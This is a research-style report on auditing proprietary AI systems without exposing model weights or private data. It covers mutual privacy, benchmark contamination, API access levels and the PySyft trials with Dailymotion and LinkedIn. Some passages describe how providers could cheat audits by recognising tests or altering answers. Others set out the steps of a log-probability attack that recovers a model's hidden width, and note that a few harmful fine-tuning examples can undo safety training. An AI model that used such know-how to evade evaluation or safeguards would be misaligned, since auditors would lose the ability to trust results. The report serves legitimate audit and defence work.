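# Remote auditing of proprietary AI systems: evaluating models on real data without exposing the model or the data

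## What remote auditing is, and what each party needs to keep private

In remote auditing, an outside auditor checks an AI system without ever receiving a copy of it. The auditor sends questions, test inputs or analysis code to wherever the system and its records are held, and gets back an answer. In stricter forms, the auditor also hides the test from the system's owner, so neither side sees the other's material.

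Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's customer-service chatbot, Rufus, by sending it prompts in several dialects of English. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized dialects, and typos widened the gap. The test required only the ability to ask questions, which any customer has. Now suppose an auditor wants to find out whether another retailer's chatbot has been giving its real customers worse answers because of how they write. The retailer will not release the model or the chat logs. The auditor will not reveal the test questions, because the retailer could then fix only the answers to those questions. Both refusals are reasonable, but together they seem to make the audit impossible.

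The retailer here is the model owner, the organisation that holds a proprietary model and decides who may use or inspect it. The model consists of weights, learned numbers that anyone with a copy can run. Outsiders normally reach it through an API, an interface that takes their requests without giving them a copy. The auditor is an outside party that tests the system or checks the owner's claims, and much of the literature calls this party the "evaluator". Within this role, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a system, from verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true. An auditor might measure the gap between dialects, or confirm a figure the retailer has already published for it.

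Two cryptographic tools, hashes and commitments, come up repeatedly in this report. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of one test question changes the hash, but nobody can read the questions from it. A commitment is a published value, often based on a hash, that binds a party to a file without revealing it. If the auditor published a commitment to the questions in March and released them in June, anyone could confirm that the questions had not changed. A hash alone is too weak for a short or guessable file, because a reader could hash guesses until one matched. The usual remedy is to mix in a long random number before hashing. A commitment does not show that a file's contents are genuine, since a retailer can commit to a doctored chat log as easily as to an unaltered one.

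The term "remote audit" also has a narrower sense, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such audits. OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*, a submission to the White House science office, describes five steps. The company hosts its system on a secure server with a specialised API. Third parties contribute data on the system's effects. The auditor writes and debugs the evaluation on mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the private ones. The parties then approve the evaluation. Finally, it runs on the real system and data, and the auditor receives the answer without the raw records. In the basic version, the company reads the auditor's code before approving it, so the workflow protects the company's privacy better than the auditor's.

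### Behaviour, records and training data

An auditor can investigate the dialect question by testing the model's behaviour, checking the records of its use, or examining its training data, and these methods may give different answers.

Testing behaviour means sending inputs to a model and scoring its outputs. The auditor controls the comparison and can ask the same thing in two dialects, but the result depends on the test text. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset used in earlier audits, which pairs tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' "translations" into standard American English. In more than a tenth of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation, so a model that reacted to swearing would have seemed to react to dialect. Audits that use invented users have a similar problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About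 LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four ways of signalling a user's group to a model (a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label), and the conclusion about bias changes with the cue.

The chat logs avoid this problem because real customers wrote them. But speakers of different dialects may shop for different things, so a gap in answer quality may come from the questions they ask rather than their dialect. Someone also has to identify which customers belong to which group, and the retailer may not know. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* uses this case, in which a third party holds the demographic data, to explain why some audits need more than two participants.

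Training data can help explain why a gap exists. Harvey and colleagues note that developers' filters for harmful content disproportionately flag text by or about minority groups, which can leave a model with too little text in a dialect to handle it well. An auditor with access to the data before and after filtering could check whether that happened here. The amount of access an auditor needs depends on the question. Looking up a single document may be enough to settle a copyright dispute but useless for a broad search for harmful material.

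### What the owner protects

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe what each side has reason to keep private. Model owners have both commercial and security reasons to protect the weights. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, by estimates the paper cites, and anyone who steals the weights has the product. Stolen weights also run without the owner's controls on misuse. Owners guard activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

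A model's architecture and training methods are worth money to competitors. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so an owner that publishes its design gives away part of its lead. Even modest requests from auditors can reveal some of that design. Auditors like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because they then need fewer repeat runs for a reliable measurement. But an outsider can use the same probabilities to work out some of the model's internal dimensions.

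Training data is expensive to assemble, especially when it includes human feedback, and it may contain personal information that data-protection law bars the owner from sharing. The chat logs raise the clearest privacy problem, because customers wrote those messages to a shop and some will have mentioned an illness or an address. Details of the safeguards are sensitive because anyone who knows how a filter works can get round it more easily.

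Some of the reasons on the list deserve less sympathy. An owner may keep its training data secret to defend against copyright claims. It may also want to obscure which version of a model the auditor tested, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. The auditor can fairly insist on an arbitrary identifier for each version. This would put little burden on the owner, because the identifiers would distinguish the versions without describing them.

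### What the auditor protects

The auditor needs to keep its test questions private. If they reach a model's training data, the model's later scores overstate its ability, which is known as benchmark contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work showing that scores are inflated more as the amount of contamination and the size of the model increase. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a question sent through the owner's API arrives on the owner's servers in plain text, and a contract or a no-logging policy only helps if it works every time. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test knowledge of cyberattacks. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that private audit firms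 could treat their prompts as intellectual property.

The auditor also needs to keep its methods and metrics private, because an owner who can recognise a test can make the system behave differently during it. The standard example is Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, duration of the run and air pressure, and turned the emission controls down at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI owner would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own machines.

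*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few answers an owner must change to cheat an audit of a system that gives yes-or-no decisions. The calculation also applies to the chatbot if the auditor marks each answer as satisfactory or not. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of satisfactory answers in the two groups, and d = p₁ − p₀ the gap between them. The owner passes if |d| is at most some tolerance ε. Changing one answer in a group of n moves that group's share by 1/n, so a failing owner must change at least (|d| − ε) × n answers to pass, where n is the size of the smaller group. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess gap of 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers.

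To detect altered answers, the auditor can plant questions to which it already knows the model's ordinary answer. If k of the n questions are planted, the owner alters m answers, and each planted question has a probability q of passing for a normal one, then the probability of catching the owner is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With 20 perfectly disguised planted questions among 400 and two altered answers, that probability is just under 10%. Godinot and colleagues propose instead that the owner answer a much larger pool of questions, from which the auditor retrieves its own selection by a cryptographic method that hides the choice. Because the owner cannot tell which answers the auditor will use, it has to falsify far more of them to have the same effect.

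Meta's public library of advertisements is a real-world example. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam adverts, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what came up. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam adverts, while adverts they had not thought to search for stayed up.

### The mutual privacy problem

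Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. The model owner knows everything in I_M and wants to keep part of it, P_M, from the evaluator. The evaluator knows everything in I_E and wants to keep part of it, P_E, from the owner. The evaluator may demand a required set, R_E, from I_M, and the owner may demand a required set, R_M, from I_E. A privacy problem exists if either party requires something the other wants to keep private, meaning that P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty. If both are non-empty, the problem is mutual.

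The paper mistakenly explains the condition P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ as the case in which the owner wants to know something the evaluator would like to keep private. By the paper's own definitions, the condition means that the evaluator needs something the owner would like to keep private. The printed explanation instead describes P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅. The definition is still correct because the same sentence also covers the opposite case.

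For the chatbot, P_M ∩ R_E contains the chat logs. The other intersection contains the auditor's questions, which is less obvious because the retailer has no direct use for them. But the retailer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and handling confidential material securely, and the easy way to get it is to watch everything the auditor does, including the questions it asks. In practice, one party has had to reveal something it wanted to keep private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the old choice as one between auditors handing over prompts and owners handing over weights. Auditors, who depend on voluntary agreements that an owner can withdraw from, have usually handed over their prompts.

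The notation makes the conflict look more rigid than it is. The auditor needs only one number, the gap in answer quality between dialects, and good grounds for believing that it came from the genuine logs. The logs are in R_E only because ordinary tools give the auditor no way to get that number without seeing them. Likewise, the retailer needs to know that the questions are within bounds, not what they are. If each side could receive just this narrower information, both intersections might become empty.

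### Five guarantees

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of how to deliver the narrower item. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen rule about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. This is hard because anyone who receives a copy of some data can do anything with it afterwards, and because sharing one fact often reveals others. A driver's licence, for example, can't prove its holder's age without also showing their name and address. The traditional solution is a trusted third party who sees everything, but this leaves open who supervises the third party. The paper breaks the task down into five guarantees.

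Input privacy means that someone can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. In the chatbot audit, a program computes the gap from the logs and runs the hidden test without showing the conversations to the auditor or the test questions to the retailer. One way to do this is to run the program in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computer whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

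Output privacy concerns what the recipient can infer from the result. Suppose the auditor asks for average answer quality by dialect and town, and one town has a single customer who writes in Jamaican English. The average for that group is then that person's score. Rounding, minimum group sizes or deliberate noise can prevent this. The auditor also needs output privacy, because a detailed breakdown of scores sent to the retailer could reveal what the test was about.

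With those two alone, the retailer could submit any data or model it liked. Input verification lets the auditor confirm that the chat logs are real, complete and unedited, and that the weights are the ones customers use. Output verification lets the auditor confirm that the figure came from the agreed program. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) sets similar goals for a cryptographic audit of a deployed model. The owner should be unable to falsify its query records, and all but a small share of its answers should come from the model that earlier passed the fairness check. Trask and colleagues allow that some projects can skip verification, such as those that pool data from household energy meters, where nobody gains by lying. The retailer's audit needs verification because a retailer facing a finding of discrimination would gain by lying.

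Flow governance, the last of the five, determines who can change the arrangement. The auditor may want to add a second question after seeing the first answer, and the retailer may want to stop the run halfway through. If the retailer alone can make changes, it can withdraw the other guarantees if it dislikes the results. Requiring both parties to approve any change is better, but the retailer can still refuse an audit at the outset, and no privacy technology can prevent that.

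### Should the auditor's methods be secret?

When an auditor hides its test, outsiders cannot see how the audit worked or judge whether it was any good. Harvey and colleagues could find the stray swear words in the paired tweets because they could read the dataset and the instructions to the crowdworkers. If an auditor had kept the same pairs private, the flaw might have gone on producing findings of dialect bias for years.

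Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for openness compelling, but reply that secrecy comes in degrees. An accreditation body could inspect and approve auditors without publishing their tests. They see an early form of this in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Disclosure could also vary by subject, with national-security tests kept private and others more open. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it, and to register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see results. A cryptographic commitment would let an auditor register a test in advance while keeping it secret. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

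These measures help, but they all depend on someone trustworthy inspecting what is kept secret, which brings back the supervision problem. Most research on manipulated audits treats the company as the adversary and the auditor as honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies the neglected case where a company works through a colluding auditor. Such an auditor benefits from keeping its method secret.

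Another complaint is that secrecy makes audits worse by cutting out the people who know the model best. After the evaluator now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more access and information, and accept that auditors working independently will sometimes rediscover what the owner already knew.

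The case for secrecy seems much stronger for the questions than for the metrics. Bucknall and colleagues imagine an owner who learns that the auditor will look only at a classifier's true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches, and who raises that rate at the expense of everything else. The problem there is auditing by a single number. An auditor who announces that it will also report false alarms gives away very little. In the dialect audit, the retailer could guess the metric, but to cheat easily it would need to know which 400 answers count. So the auditor could publish the scoring rule for others to critique, keep the questions hidden while they are in use, and release them afterward.

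## Testing a model through an API run by its owner

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run any test on its own machines without anyone else seeing the questions. Auditors routinely do this with models whose weights are public. Owners of proprietary models almost never share their weights, even under a confidentiality agreement. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator that has received the weights of a leading proprietary model to keep a benchmark secret.

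In a supervised visit, the auditor goes to where the model is kept. OpenMined describes how this works at the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where researchers study sensitive government data. A researcher with "special sworn status" enters a secure building without electronics and writes an analysis on one of its computers. The researcher then submits the code to an employee and leaves. If the project passes review, the employee runs the code and sends the researcher the results.

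An on-site visit could allow very deep inspection of an AI system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person, and expect on-site work to be more flexible than an API. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluation to other formats but call it currently unfeasible. A visit also does little to protect the auditor's privacy, since the owner can read whatever the auditor types into the owner's computer.

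Most outside evaluators test models through an API. This is cheap, requires no travel and keeps the weights with the owner. However, auditors can only request what the owner's engineers have built the interface to return. OpenMined points out that this works well when many auditors want the same thing but badly when their needs differ, because the owner then has to keep writing new functions.

### Where a test question goes

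Suppose the auditor sends the retailer's chatbot a complaint about a late parcel, written in African American English. Encryption protects the message only until the retailer's server decrypts it for the model. The request normally includes an account key, so the retailer knows who sent it. If the retailer rents its model from another company, the text also goes to that company's servers.

OpenAI rents out models in this way and publishes its rules for retaining data. By default, it logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. The logs may contain the prompt, the response and the output of automatic classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some API features need to store more data to work.

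Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises approved customers that it will not keep prompts or responses after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them. It also promises not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Zero data retention is useful because OpenAI cannot later train on questions it did not store.

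The promise of zero retention covers only what happens to the data after processing, and the auditor cannot confirm that the data was deleted. Bucknall and colleagues add that it is unclear whether owners apply zero retention to outside evaluations.

Zero retention also conflicts with safety monitoring, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring retention for its most capable models, even for customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud under zero-retention terms. Business customers objected. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the policy. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30 days as the rule for every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2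 unless the company expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero retention with the Fable models for "their own internal business applications", and is phasing in a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

An outside audit is not obviously an internal business application, so an auditor may need special permission from the company it is auditing. According to its documentation, Anthropic may also keep flagged content regardless of its arrangement with the customer. An auditor's questions about cyberattacks seem more likely than most to trigger a misuse filter, so the owner may keep the questions that most need to be secret.

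### Does exposure change the score?

A logged question does no harm until someone uses it, either to train a model or to choose between versions of one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of choosing between model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Arena let a few companies test unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Because every score is partly luck, the highest of several scores tends to overstate the model's quality.

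To test how much chance affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper's simulations are harder to use because the reported gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Most of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is simple and hard to dispute.

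The 27 variants show the effect of choosing which result to publish. They are sometimes cited as a reason to keep test questions secret, though they don't show that any questions leaked. Secrecy is still relevant because an owner who has logged a fixed set of questions can rerun them on as many candidate versions as it likes and submit the best-scoring one to the next audit.

Singh and colleagues also report that a company serving its own model through an API can collect every prompt the Arena sends to it, while a company whose model someone else hosts may have to request access to a 20% share. They trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the Arena's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. So an owner can gain from seeing the kind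 of question an auditor asks, even if it never trains on the test questions themselves.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how training on the exact test questions affects scores. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared at every level of contamination, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

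A single copy barely changed the models' scores, but it did lower their loss, which measures how badly they predict the reference solutions token by token (a token is a word or part of one). With one copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss than the researchers estimated any amount of computing power could achieve on clean text.

One leaked log could still be harmful, because the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial model has, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and commercial models are trained on a great deal of it.

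The stage at which the questions enter training probably matters more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three repetitions of six benchmarks mixed with 10,000 clean examples, scored 53.3% on average, against 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. Three repetitions raised the score here, while ten had almost no effect in Schaeffer's experiment. The models and tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but an auditor should probably worry most about logs that feed into fine-tuning.

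Some benchmark creators already plan for leaks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, has a fully private test set and a "semi-private" one for models behind commercial APIs. OpenAI's o3 model was tested on the semi-private set. Bucknall and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators accept that this set may leak and hold back the fully private set. As a result, the best-protected questions are never used on the proprietary models people most want to test.

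Schaeffer's results suggest an easier precaution: keeping a reworded version of each question in reserve. If a model does much worse on the reworded questions, it has probably memorised the originals. The auditor can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its words more randomly. At a temperature of 1, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. Both checks reveal memorised answers, but neither would catch an owner who had trained the model on thousands of similar questions. The owner may also have a copy of the reserve questions once the auditor has sent them through the API.

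### APIs that offer more than ordinary access

Ordinary users see only the text a model produces. An owner can let an auditor see and do more without giving up the weights.

The simplest addition to the API's text output is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose a chatbot has to answer yes or no to a refund request, and answers yes to one particular message 70% of the time. Using text alone, an auditor would have to send that message about 320 times to estimate the figure to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323). If the API also returns the probabilities, the auditor can get the figure from one reply, then send the same request in another dialect and compare. The method works less well for long answers, where the verdict depends on more than one token. It also doesn't help the auditor determine whether these were the right messages to test.

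Some auditors need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a chatbot's refusal to explain how to break into a computer does not show whether it could have explained. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a "helpful only" version, which will attempt whatever the user requests, alongside the version meant for release, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. An evaluator can then compare the versions to tell how much of the model's good behaviour depends on a filter that someone might get round.

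The institute's list also includes fine-tuning through an API. The auditor uploads examples, the owner's computers train a copy of the model on them, and the auditor tests the result. This can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. However, the auditor has to give the examples to the owner, and examples on a dangerous subject may be as sensitive as the test.

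The deepest form of remote access lets the auditor examine and change the model's activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system. In one example, a researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and forces three neurons to a high value. Before anything runs, NNsight, the software on the researcher's computer, records the experiment as a graph of the operations and the points in the model where they apply. It then sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service.

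NDIF already has the model loaded. Its computers run the prompt, carry out the researcher's operations at the marked points and return only the values the researcher asked to save. With those three neurons switched on, the model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Several researchers can share one loaded model because no experiment permanently changes it. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy.

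*Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), lists available models including Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B, both of which have public weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they think owners could adopt the method. An owner would need tighter controls on what users can save, since NDIF has little reason to stop users from copying weights that are free to download. The auditor would also reveal more than it does now, because the owner could see the audit's method in the graph, in addition to seeing the question.

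### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect weights and activations, fine-tune the model and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. The paper also describes an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any of these procedures through an API but cannot copy the weights.

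Their central argument is that a finite set of questions can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because the number of possible questions is practically unlimited. Gradients make the search for failures more efficient because they point towards inputs that are likely to cause them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones, so a black-box auditor can get some of the benefits of white-box methods.

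Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers to people who say they are liberal or conservative. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model won't pander in this way, although a more capable classifier might still succeed.

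The retailer's auditor would learn much less from the same method. A model has to encode differences in spelling and grammar to interpret a message, so a classifier could almost certainly identify the dialect from the activations, but that wouldn't show that the model gives worse answers because of the dialect. The best evidence for that is the answers, which a black-box test can measure. White-box access would help later, in finding the cause. The paper's title therefore seems right about audits that try to rule out rare or hidden failures, but too strong for audits that measure how well a product serves its ordinary customers.

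Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The risk of a leak is a stronger argument against direct access. They reply that the weights can stay on the owner's servers, that auditors can sign the same confidentiality agreements as staff, and that staff may be the greater risk because competitors regularly recruit them.

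Casper and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the weights on the server does not fully protect them. An owner could probably share a small subset of the weights safely, but some combinations of weights and activations might let an outsider reconstruct the rest. The researchers want a procedure for owners to challenge particular requests. Tlaie and Farrell's survey of testing methods suggests a possible compromise of sharing only one layer's activations, which is all that several useful techniques need.

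### How detailed outputs leak the model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that token probabilities alone can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model turns a short list of numbers into a long one. Let g(p) be the h hidden numbers it has computed for a prompt p, and let W be a matrix of weights with one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The scores for the next token are

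z = W g(p).

The model's hidden width, h, is much smaller than l. In the smallest LLaMA model, for instance, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. Every score vector z is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all the score vectors lie in a space of at most h dimensions, even though each has l entries. If h were 2, an attacker who had collected two independent score vectors could write every later one as a combination of them.

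The attacker therefore sends many random prompts and counts how many of the resulting vectors are independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, then stops. In practice, rounding errors mean the later vectors are never exact combinations of the earlier ones, so Carlini and colleagues compute the singular values of the collected vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend in each direction, and look for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

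No commercial API that they knew of returned the whole vector. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. That was enough. Suppose R is the token the model would normally pick. The attacker adds a large bias B to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside R. If y is the log-probability that the API reports, then for each of the four tokens i,

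z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B,

because every log-probability in the reply contains the same normalising term, which cancels in the subtraction. The attacker repeats this with other groups of four. There is no need to cover the whole vocabulary, since scores for slightly more than h tokens are enough to find h.

Finding the width cost $1 for OpenAI's ada model (1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048). For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo it cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also noticed that auditors could use the weakness to detect some kinds of model update.

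Carlini and colleagues also recovered the matrix W for some of the models, up to an unknown transformation, but saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The attack therefore leaks real information to a competitor, but only a fact about the architecture and one layer out of many.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests forbidding users to combine biases with log-probabilities in a single request, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both, or adding noise to the scores. These defences also affect honest auditors who rely on the same features. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors the probabilities under a legal agreement, and suggest that owners might be able to detect the systematic requests an attack needs.

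An owner could also defend against this attack by returning probabilities for only a few fixed tokens, such as "yes" and "no", and refusing biases. Vectors with two entries span at most two dimensions, so an attacker using this method would learn nothing useful from them, while the auditor of refund decisions would still get the figure it wanted. Limiting the number of questions would not be enough by itself, because a model computes a new score vector for every token it writes. Four hundred answers of 100 tokens each would produce 40,000 vectors, far more than the width of the models in these experiments.

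### What outside evaluators get

In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly used the owner's API with a few privileges. Some had higher request limits, some had subsidised credits and some could do custom fine-tuning. Otherwise their access was much like an ordinary user's, and owners did not disclose the exact terms. The AI Security Institute had asked for much more, including guarantees that owners would not log its tests.

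Trask and colleagues describe a similar situation in 2026. Many evaluators work directly with a model's weights for certain high-stakes tests, such as reading or steering its activations. But those who get that access to the leading proprietary models tend to have close ties to the owner, and some are its employees.

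## Sending the auditor's code to the owner's private records

An API lets an auditor question the retailer's chatbot but doesn't give access to its past conversations. To find out how real customers have fared, the auditor needs to analyse the chat logs, which the retailer will not hand over. The auditor can instead send its analysis code to run where the logs are kept.

OpenMined described how to do this in 2023 and published a tutorial with working code. The software, PySyft, is a free Python library. OpenMined began with logs because it considers them better evidence than test questions, which can only suggest how a model might treat people.

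### How the query server works

The owner first decides how much the auditor will have to take on trust. OpenMined lists five versions of its system, ranging from the simplest, in which the auditor has to trust that the records are genuine, to the most elaborate, in which faking them would be very difficult. The tutorial covers the simplest version.

The owner then starts a server on its own computers and uploads a real and a mock copy of each dataset. The auditor can download the mock copy but cannot see the real one. In the tutorial, the dataset is a log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

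Next, the auditor writes an ordinary Python function and tries it on the mock data. The tutorial's function runs each response through a hate-speech classifier and returns the scores. For the retailer, the function might group conversations by dialect, score the chatbot's answers and return the average score for each dialect. Once the function works, the auditor ties it to a particular dataset and submits it with a description of the project.

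The owner reads the code, runs it on the mock data and discusses any changes with the auditor. This review takes some skill, because a function that appears to return an average could hide a customer's postcode in the later decimal places. The code may also load outside software, as the tutorial's function does with its classifier, and the owner has to trust that too. If the owner approves, the function runs on the real data and the auditor downloads the answer.

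In the tutorial's last steps, the owner runs the function on the real log, looks at the result, and then types a command that deposits it on the server for the auditor to collect. Because the owner sees the result first and the command accepts any value, the owner could withhold the result or deposit a different one. OpenMined acknowledges that in this version the auditor must trust the owner not to have faked or swapped the data.

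### The Christchurch Call trials

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The governments of New Zealand and France responded by founding the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies. Its members promised to examine whether their algorithms steer people towards extremist content. Outside researchers could not check this without access to the companies' private data, so in 2022 the coalition set up an Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to develop and test OpenMined's software.

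Twitter, one of the initiative's partners, had started working with OpenMined that January. Twitter's own researchers had found that its algorithm amplified politicians' tweets, and that in six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, it amplified the political right more than the left. They wanted to know whether the cause was the algorithm's design or the way people used the site. Twitter had published only aggregate figures, which were not enough for outsiders to repeat the study.

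According to *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (United Nations, 2023), the trial used synthetic data imitating Twitter's records, and the largest dataset had about a billion rows. A trusted outsider used PySyft to try to reproduce the study on this data. The trial could show that the software worked at a large scale, but it could not confirm anything about Twitter's algorithm. Twitter had said in *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML* that it hoped to share the real data afterwards. *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's collection of techniques for checking AI systems, lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as platforms where the initiative deployed the software in its first phase, which ended in November 2023.

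Dailymotion, a French video site, provided real data, which *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes as a set of 10 million recommendation records. Beers and Toner add that the data linked each video's ID, title and tags to how heavily the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers proposed to study whether Dailymotion amplified "suggestive" videos and submitted their code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion's staff reviewed every query by hand.

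Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues report that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. They think Dailymotion may have designed those two that way to protect brands or comply with regulations. The two accounts are compatible, since an algorithm can recommend some highly suggestive videos without disproportionately amplifying them.

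Dailymotion's own system produced the suggestiveness score, which combined signals of violence and sexual content. If that system tended to miss some kind of violent video, the audit would have missed it too. The researchers could have included their own classifier in the code they sent, but it would have needed the videos, not just their titles and tags. The score was also the closest the published trials came to the extremist content that had prompted the initiative.

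LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data. According to OpenDP, a project that makes privacy software, each row recorded the top post in one user's feed during one session. Four researchers submitted queries about industries and job advertisements. LinkedIn required differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that the answer reveals little about any one person.

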